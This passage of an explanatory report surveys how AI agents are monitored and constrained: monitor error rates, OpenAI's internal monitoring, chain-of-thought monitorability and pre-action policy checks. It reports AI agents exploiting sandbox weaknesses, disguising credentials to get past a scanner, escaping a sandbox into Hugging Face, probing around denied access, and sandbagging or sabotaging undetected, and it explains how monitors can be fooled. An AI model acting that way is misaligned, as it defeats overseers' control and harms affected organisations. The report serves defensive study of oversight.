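In Agent 365, an agent's permission to write activity records is separate from the permission to read them. Pozin and Baroudi also describe retention periods and legal holds, which preserve material needed for litigation, but they don't describe a way to detect altered entries. They say retention and legal holds cover interactions between people and agents, so a buyer should check whether tool calls and exchanges between agents are also preserved.

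### Three platforms compared

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer agent identities and activity records. Microsoft's documentation gives the release status of most functions. The details below for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform come from Sure, who lists functions without their release status. A buyer would still need to find out which of those are ready for use.

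| Function | Microsoft Agent 365 on 1 May 2026 | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Google's agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Generally available; automatic import from Amazon and Google in preview | Not in Sure's list | Agent Registry |
| Agent identity | Each agent has an Entra identity | Identity service | Agent Identity |
| Activity records | Activity metrics generally available; threat searches across agent logs in preview | Observability service | Observability functions |
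| Access control | Risk-based rules generally available for agents using a person's access; in preview for agents with their own | Gateway and policy controls | Agent Gateway and access policies |
| Detection and blocking | Risk flags and manual blocking generally available; automatic blocking during a run in preview | Guardrails | Model Armor |

"Generally available" can be misleading when it describes a whole product. Microsoft (2026) lists Agent 365 as generally available for agents that work behind the scenes with their own access, but the risk-based access rules for those agents were still in preview. A company could buy Agent 365 for a background agent and find that one of its main controls was unfinished.

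Microsoft had only announced some functions. It planned a June 2026 preview in which Defender would block coding agents that behaved maliciously. It also planned to let administrators start, stop and delete agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Pozin and Baroudi, writing on the same day, describe deletion as already possible where the other platform supports it. It would be prudent for anyone relying on deletion to test it before an emergency.

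### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, gives a broader picture of what agent products offer. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a web browser or computer screen, and 13 were enterprise platforms. Every agent had to be able to perform general tasks with little supervision and be publicly available, so the sample excludes agents that AI laboratories use only internally.

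Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four agents made substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents showed detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces, which is weaker evidence of what the agent did. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. Five had a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions live.

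Stop functions were more common. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none despite working autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let staff stop every agent or withdraw one from use, so staff could not stop one bad run and leave the others working.

These counts measure only what companies documented. An enterprise platform may keep traces that its public pages do not mention, and Staufer and colleagues often could not tell whether staff could monitor individual runs. Products have also changed since December 2025. Still, the counts show that a buyer at the time could not assume an agent came with a usable trace, and could not always learn from public documents whether it did.

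### Whether a record can change a run

Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, objects that tools for observing agents are "inherently retrospective". They collect logs and traces for people to inspect later but do not influence the agent while it works. An agent may drift from its task or build on an earlier tool error until it can no longer recover, and the log can then only help explain the failure. Cruz argues for a separate layer of software that follows each run and changes its course, for example by adjusting the agent's memory or starting a recovery.

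The objection is correct about a trace that nobody reads until the following week. As a criticism of supervision, it depends partly on Cruz's definitions. Cruz classes software that both observes a run and intervenes in it as "runtime infrastructure", so observation tools have no influence on a run by definition. Supervisors can use both kinds of tool. Chan and colleagues propose pausing an agent after a suspicious action until someone confirms that the user approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. In Pozin and Baroudi's example, Defender detects an agent misusing its access to email, blocks the call and alerts the security team.

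Live alerts still leave a delay. Microsoft's software sends activity records to Agent 365 in batches, by default every five seconds, and a person then needs time to read the alert and respond. Suppose someone tricks the refund agent into paying out £60 every ten minutes. If the third payment triggers an alert and the manager suspends the refund tool just after the fourth, the shop loses £240. If nobody notices the fraud until an audit at the end of a 40-hour week, it loses £14,400. The same alert would not help a customer whose medical details the agent had already emailed to a stranger. Supervision is therefore much better at limiting repeated harm than at preventing a single irreversible act, unless software can block the act.

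A live monitor will also miss some harm because no single action looks wrong. If the agent refuses refunds slightly more often to customers who write in poor English, each refusal may look reasonable, and only a comparison of several thousand traces would reveal the pattern. The record is the better tool here. It comes too late to prevent those refusals, but staff can use it to find and pay the affected customers and correct the agent's instructions.

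## The case for automated monitors that alert staff

A full record helps only if someone reads it, and busy agents produce more than people can read. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warn that agents quickly write more code than people can thoroughly review. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents in five months. Even ten million would be about 67,000 runs a day. Reading each for one minute would take about 140 people working eight hours a day, every day, so software has to choose which runs people look at.

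Software may also catch dangerous commands more reliably than people do. Anthropic ran the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers through the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers had refused 13.6%. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier to detect.

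Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and a model graded the harm.

### Rules, anomalies and language models

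A rule-based monitor raises an alert when activity meets a condition that someone wrote in advance. The shop could ask for an alert whenever the refund agent pays twice on one order or emails an address that is not in the customer's record. Such rules run quickly and take little compute, and staff can see exactly why an alert fired, but they catch only what their writers foresaw. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called CARE that addresses this limit by passing any case the rules cannot settle to a language model. Its rules cover each command's syntax, the files it touches and where its contents came from.

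Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline of normal behaviour. If the refund agent usually makes 40 refunds a day, the monitor might raise an alert at 90, or when the agent opens the payroll folder for the first time. This can expose a fraud that nobody thought to write a rule for. But unusual activity is often harmless, and the shop would get a burst of alerts every January when customers return Christmas presents. The monitor can also miss fraud if customers were already exploiting the agent when the shop measured its normal refund rate, because the baseline then includes the fraudulent refunds.

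A language-model monitor receives the agent's activity with instructions on what to look for, and returns a judgement. It can use context, for example to flag that the agent issued three refunds when the customer asked for one. But it costs more to run than a rule, its judgements can vary, and misleading text in the activity may cause wrong judgements.

Designers therefore have to decide what to show the monitor. Anthropic shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and removes everything else. The agent's explanations could lead the classifier to rate a dangerous action as safe, and tool results could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's request. However, with this restriction the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.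 OpenAI's internal monitor instead reads everything, including the agent's written reasoning.

### From an alert to a decision

Suppose a monitor flags a run in which the refund agent sent three payments to the same address. The platform gives the alert a severity level, attaches the trace and merges it with other alerts about the same run. Someone then triages the alert, deciding whether it needs investigation and how soon. A reviewer opens the trace, checks it against the payment service's records, and either dismisses the alert or acts on it by suspending the refund tool and recovering the money. The shop can use the outcome to improve the monitor. Repeated dismissals suggest a rule is too broad, and confirmed frauds become test cases for the next version.

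A monitor that reads finished runs can use the full record of what the agent did and does not slow the agent down, but the reviewer can then only limit or repair harm that has already begun. A check that runs before each action can prevent the harm, but it has to decide quickly, without knowing what the agent will do next, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a check of the second sort. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted space where it can edit permitted files and run local commands but cannot use the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review approves or denies the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect on workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside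 the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720, but Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. It denied 90.2% of prompt-injection attacks when the test also included other kinds, such as destructive deletions, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. Their testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review does not monitor actions inside the sandbox, so the 9,280 actions there need another monitor.

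A command's text may not show what the command will do, so software that reads only the text has the same difficulty as a person asked to approve a script called "setup.py". In an example from Wu and colleagues, the same clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because it follows instructions in a file in each project.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandboxed copy that it can restore. It records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which network connections it attempted, and a language model compares those effects with the user's request. If the model flags a mismatch, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests where the researchers hid deletions and overwrites inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems.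 Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built this benchmark themselves and ran each task once. The method also works much better for files than for payments, because restoring a local snapshot can't bring back money that has left the shop's account.

### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for its auto mode classifier. Read-only tools run without this check, as do edits to files inside the project, which developers can inspect through version control. For most other actions, the classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage uses the same material but reasons about it before deciding.

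| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history.

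The 17% figure is more informative than the results on invented leaks because it comes from real mistakes, but it rests on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

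An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left the target, extent or risk of the change unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project, which the classifier never examined. Among the 160 actions it examined, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose difficult tasks and say their result does not contradict Anthropic's. But people often give agents vague instructions, and an organisation whose staff do so should not expect a miss rate as low as 17%.

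Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld, so the gains were not limited to the examples Anthropic saw. The attacks differ from the 52 real mistakes, so the 7% does not replace the 17% miss rate on those mistakes.

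### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 80% of harmful actions (its recall) and 0.5% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 8 harmful actions and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so roughly one in 626 of the alerts staff receive is real.

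Reviewing those alerts at five minutes each would take 417 hours. Most of the reviewers would never see a real one, and they would soon have the same reasons for clicking through alerts as Anthropic's testers had for clicking through approval prompts. Suppose a second, slower monitor examines every alert first and passes 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones to the reviewers.

| | First monitor alone | With a second review stage |
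|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 8 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | About 100 |
| Alerts that reach staff | About 5,008 | About 107 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 417 hours | 9 hours |

With the second stage, the system misses nearly one more action in ten, but staff can read every alert carefully. Unless a single missed action could ruin the company, this is often worthwhile, because people reading 5,008 alerts would probably overlook some of the eight real ones.

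The example also shows why test results can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be in use. On a test set with 1,000 harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones, the same monitor would raise 800 true alerts and five false ones. Its recall and false-alarm rate would be unchanged, but more than 99% of its alerts would be correct. Buyers need to know how often their own agents take harmful actions before they can estimate how many people they need to read alerts.

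False alarms are less of a burden when they do not go to people. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be 4,000 in a million. It returns each block to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. In an interactive session, auto mode escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

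In March 2026, OpenAI described its internal monitor for agents that can reach some company systems and may be able to read, or try to alter, the code behind their own safeguards. According to Tarre, the monitor used the model GPT-5.4 Thinking and read each session after it ended, including the messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It assigned suspicious sessions a category and severity within 30 minutes of completion and alerted staff. It covered standard internal deployments and missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups.

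Over five months, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed.

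Staff can respond to an alert by correcting instructions that encouraged an agent's behavior. In one of the cases, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction before it settled on a permitted approach. Reviewers concluded that OpenAI's instructions to the agent had encouraged these attempts, and the company rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

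Behaviour of the highest severity could have occurred even though there were no alerts at that level, because the monitor could have missed it. OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Suppose five runs had involved scheming. A monitor that catches 80% of such runs would miss all five only about once in 3,000 times, so zero alerts would be good evidence that those runs had not happened. If the model hid its aims well enough that the monitor caught only 10% of such runs, the monitor would miss all five 59% of the time. A serious run could also have received too low a severity level.

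The comparison with employee reports is inconclusive because it tests the monitor only on incidents that people noticed. OpenAI also reported a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but said the test was easier than real deployment in several ways.

### The pause over a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how one model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

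In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's rules said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already copied the method. In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that others had submitted privately. When a scanner blocked its request because it contained a credential, the model disguised the credential and wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

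OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what their sessions were doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews it and decides whether to continue. This leaves the decision to someone who knows the task's purpose but also wants it finished.

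OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It gave no rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The severity judgements are also debatable, because one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

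By October, OpenAI had built several stages of review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Activation probes are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal calculations instead of its text. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. The investigative agent can reconstruct events from several transcripts and run code to examine the evidence. For its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the reviewing model.

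OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear for further review. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but it is unlikely to find them when they are very rare. In the invented example, the first monitor missed two harmful actions among nearly a million. A 5% sample would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them, and the next reviewer would still have to recognise it as harmful.

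Two incidents give some idea of how fast the newer system works. OpenAI replayed the records of an earlier incident in which its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems. The replay was an easy test because the designers knew about that attack when they built the system. A live incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

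### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

OpenAI's March monitor used an OpenAI model to review the work of other OpenAI models. Critics warn that models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so a monitor might accept a destructive command for the same reason the agent proposed it. They also warn that if a model pursued hidden aims, a monitor built from the same model might choose not to report it.

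Defenders reply that an organisation can use several different monitors. How much this helps depends on whether they miss different actions. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of harmful actions get past both, but if they always miss the same actions, 20% still do. Either way, the second monitor adds false alarms if it flags different harmless actions from the first. If each wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, and staff get an alert whenever either one flags something, a million harmless actions could produce nearly 10,000 false alarms, compared with 5,000 from a single monitor.

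Anthropic's experiment suggests that even a person and a machine can miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of the commands overall. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that an inattentive person will catch what the software misses.

Monitors that examine different evidence are more likely to miss different things than two models that read the same text. A rule about payment totals gives the same result however persuasively an agent writes. Caper checks what a command did, and activation probes measure activity inside the model. Anthropic argues that its classifier complements a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The classifier may block an action even if the model conceals its reasoning, and the reasoning may reveal the model's intention when its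 actions look harmless.

### Monitoring what the model writes to itself

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can watch a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of intent to misbehave. A monitor could then alert staff before the model acts. The paper recommends using the method alongside others, because it misses some misbehaviour and changes in how developers build models could weaken it.

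In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This was encouraging early evidence, because a model with little such control will find it hard to hide a plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's technical report on the model calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI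 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and they do not show that Astra does so unprompted. It also reports that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, but if the flags came partly from reading its reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour was harder to detect there.

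OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. The researchers studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some changes in model design increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect.

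The loss would not affect Anthropic's classifier, which never reads the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's reviewing model would still have the tool calls and their results, but it would have fewer chances to detect a plan before the agent acts on it.

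## The case for limits enforced before an action runs

A monitor can stop a harmful action only if it detects that the action is harmful, and every monitor misses some. An enforced limit works even when nobody has noticed a problem, because the platform applies it whatever the agent decides. If a shop's refund tool blocks any payment above £100, it will block a £900 refund whether the agent misread the policy or a customer tricked it.

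Limits are also easier to test than agents. Nobody can list everything the refund agent might do, but a developer can try the rule with payments of £99, £100 and £101 before release and expect the same results next year. The shop can also work out the most it could lose. If the tool stops paying once the day's refunds reach £2,000, wrongful refunds cannot cost more than £2,000 a day, provided the rule works and the agent has no other way to move money. With approval gates and monitors, the shop can only estimate how often they will miss a bad action, and that estimate may be wrong when an agent behaves in a new way.

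Staff can then concentrate on exceptions. If 1,000 refund requests arrive in a day and the rules settle 970 of them, the manager has only 30 to review. The same reasoning appeals to people who work on automated finance. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* points out that financial agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. See and Tan (2026) argue in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* that agent payments in regulated settings need safeguards that still work when people are not continuously involved.

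Limits also block honest requests. A customer with a broken £140 mixer has to wait for the manager, and tighter limits will make more honest customers wait.

### The six agencies' cautious version

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026, recommends both enforcing limits on agents and restricting the tasks they are given. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containing risk over efficiency.

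The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, through credentials that expire when the task is done. A high-impact action should require a credential issued for that action. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. When one agent delegates authority to another, the grant should have an expiry time and a record of who made it.

The agencies also want a central policy decision point, a service that checks identity and authority for each request. One of their scenarios shows what can happen without it. An organisation approves a support agent's access once, at start-up, and connects a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing that component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the old approval, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check,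 and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies recommend monitoring agents with several independent systems that check the agents' reports against system logs. Agents should run in environments where they cannot write to those logs, and should automatically lose some permissions if they behave unexpectedly.

Human control starts with deciding which actions need approval, and the agencies reserve that decision for the system's designers or operators. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. High-stakes actions also need a person's approval, and requests to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed them. Approval by several agents may add little if the agents all run on the same model.

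To keep mistakes reversible, the agencies recommend that organisations classify actions partly by how easily staff can undo them, and keep earlier versions of an agent so that they can restore one that behaved well. Restoring an earlier version of a refund agent would not recover refunds already paid, so the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in phases and reducing it after failures.

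This advice rests on professional judgement, and its scenarios are hypothetical. The guidance does not measure how well any of the controls work or rank them for an organisation that cannot afford them all. Although it restricts agents to low-risk tasks, it also sets rules for high-stakes actions. The agencies explain that an agent approved for low-risk work might otherwise progress to riskier activities on its own.

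### One tool call through a policy check

Suppose the refund agent asks to refund £60 for the cracked kettle. Software between the agent and the payment service holds the call and takes it through five steps:

1. Identify the agent from its credentials, and the person for whom it is acting.
2. Look up its authority. This agent may refund up to £100 on orders delivered within the last thirty days.
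3. Compare the call with the rules, taking into account the order, any earlier refunds and the day's total.
4. Allow the call, deny it, limit it or escalate it to a person.
5. Record the request, the rule and its version, the facts used and the outcome.

The first step has to check the permissions of the person making the request as well as the agent's. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent has broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A check that also considered the insider's permissions could have blocked the deletion.

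The facts in the third step should come from somewhere other than the agent. If the check accepts the agent's claim that the kettle arrived nine days ago, a customer who can mislead the agent can also get past the thirty-day rule. The check should read the delivery date from the order system.

Limiting a call means letting only part of it through. The platform might allow a refund only to the card used for the purchase, or return only the name and address when the agent requests a customer's whole file. The agent can then keep working, but the platform should tell it what has changed, or the agent may tell the customer that something happened when it did not.

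The reason recorded for each blocked action helps staff find rules that stop too much legitimate work. The agent also needs some explanation so that it can tell the customer what happens next. Giving it the exact threshold may be unwise, because an agent told of a £100 limit could split a £140 refund into two smaller ones to get around it.

### A payment under Singapore's SAFR framework

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR puts a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution, so that no action runs until the agent has declared it and the institution has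 authorised and assessed it. SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and MAS does not present it as a sign of future rules.

Fintech News Singapore describes four components: agent identity, a repository of controls, a "disposition engine", and an audit log. For each proposed action, the engine can approve it for automatic execution, reject it, send it for human review, or let it proceed with a flag for monitoring.

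Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists routine payments within a predefined mandate among the uses of AI agents. Suppose a manufacturer's treasury agent proposes to pay S$48,000 to a packaging supplier. According to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*, the identity check establishes whether an agent is recognised and registered. This one is, and the finance director has authorised it to pay approved suppliers up to S$50,000 at a time.

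The controls repository supplies the rules for this payment, which cover the agent's mandate, changes to suppliers' bank details and unusual invoices. The disposition engine applies them. The amount is within the mandate, the bank details have not changed and the invoice looks normal, so the engine approves the payment. The audit log stores a tamper-evident record of the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. The payment system receives the instruction only after these steps.

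Small changes to the payment would lead to other outcomes under the manufacturer's rules:

| Proposed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| S$48,000 to a regular supplier, with a normal invoice | Runs automatically |
| S$48,000 to the same supplier, whose invoices have risen by a third | Runs, with a flag for monitoring |
| S$48,000 to the same supplier, whose bank details changed yesterday | Goes to human review |
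| S$80,000 to the same supplier | Rejected |

The flag suits the larger invoice because the manufacturer can dispute an overcharge with a supplier it knows. It would be wrong for the payment with changed bank details, because a fraudster could empty the new account before anyone read the alert. Both outcomes depend on someone having written a suitable rule. Without a rule for changed bank details, the third payment would have run automatically.

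Fintech News Singapore names Mastercard, Visa and Manulife among the companies in SAFR's use-case examples. These examples show that companies can fit the framework to real work, but they don't measure how many bad payments it stops or how many good ones it delays. Tan (2026), in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, reports that MAS has released an open-source reference implementation. Other institutions can now try the framework more easily because they can inspect and adapt this working code.

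The identity check is harder when the agent belongs to a customer. The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports a 19 November speech in which MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said that a bank does not know whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following instructions. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks the same as the customer. In SAFR's next phase, MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank find out whom the agent represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it came from and how reliable it is. MAS also plans a sandbox where companies can test agents on treasury management and payments.

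### Why permission for each action is not enough

The check in the SAFR example judged one payment at a time, but some violations appear only in a sequence of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Many agents need both permissions, and either action alone may be harmless, but together they can leak data. A conventional permission system does not consider what the agent has already done, so it treats this email like any other.

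Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that evaluate each action in light of the agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. In plain notation, each policy is a function:

*probability of a violation = policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)*

The state of the organisation includes relevant facts from outside the run, such as what other agents have done. The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same probability even though the agent is unpredictable. An ordinary permission is a special case of this function that ignores the path. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes some paths less likely but does not evaluate any of them, so it cannot stop an action.

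Kaptein and colleagues apply this to an information barrier, which separates staff at a financial institution who know about confidential deals from staff who trade. One agent works on the advisory side and another on the trading side. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, but together they have breached the barrier.

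With invented probabilities, and with the barrier in force throughout, a policy for the advisory agent might give these results:

- policy(advisory agent, no earlier steps, read the deal data, barrier in force) = 0
- policy(advisory agent, no earlier steps, delegate to the trading agent, barrier in force) = 0
- policy(advisory agent, has read the deal data, delegate to the trading agent, barrier in force) = 0.9

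The last two lines have the same proposed action but different paths. The platform can block the delegation or escalate it before the trading agent receives anything. This also protects against a leak in the other direction, since the request itself might name the company in the deal. The platform needs access to both agents' paths, because a check on the trading agent alone could miss the breach. That agent only received a task, looked something up and replied.

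The shop has a simpler version of this problem. A customer can stay under the £50 approval threshold by asking for two £40 refunds on different days. The refunds belong to separate runs, so the path of the second run does not include the first refund. The shop has to keep a running total for each customer in the organisation's state and apply the threshold to that total.

In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, a "policy engine" evaluates the policies across all of an organisation's agents and keeps the expected number of violations within an acceptable bound. If 1,000 proposed actions each had a 0.2% chance of violating a policy, the organisation would expect two violations. It might accept two late replies to customers but not two breaches of an information barrier, so it would need separate bounds for different kinds of violation.

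These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities they use. An institution that has seen few breaches has little basis for choosing 0.9 over 0.5, and Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem. Their paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how many harmful sequences such policies would catch in practice.

Rules about paths can also block too much. The barrier policy would stop the advisory agent from asking the trading agent what time the market closes. A narrower policy that examined the content of each request would allow that question, but it would have to judge language and would therefore make the same kinds of errors as a language-model monitor. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that restrictions can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated.

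### Inside the agent's process or outside it

A developer can put a policy check in the agent's own program, where it runs just before each tool call. An organisation can instead run the check as a separate service that every call must pass through. The separate service is harder to evade but takes more work to adopt.

| | Inside the agent's process | In a separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A developer adds code to one agent | Staff route every agent's calls through the service |
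| Running cost | Little delay and no extra service | A short delay on each call and a service to maintain |
| Information available | Anything in the agent's program | The calls, plus whatever else the agent or other systems send |
| Changing a rule | Update each agent | Change it once |
| If the agent can run code | It may be able to alter or skip the check | It cannot alter the check but may find a way around it |

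Kaptein and colleagues consider checks inside the agent useful self-regulation but not governance. They argue that an agent that can write code could in principle bypass such checks, and that nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. These checks still catch many ordinary mistakes. If the refund agent has no tool for running code, a £100 limit inside the refund tool may be enough, but a coding agent that can edit its own program needs a check it cannot change.

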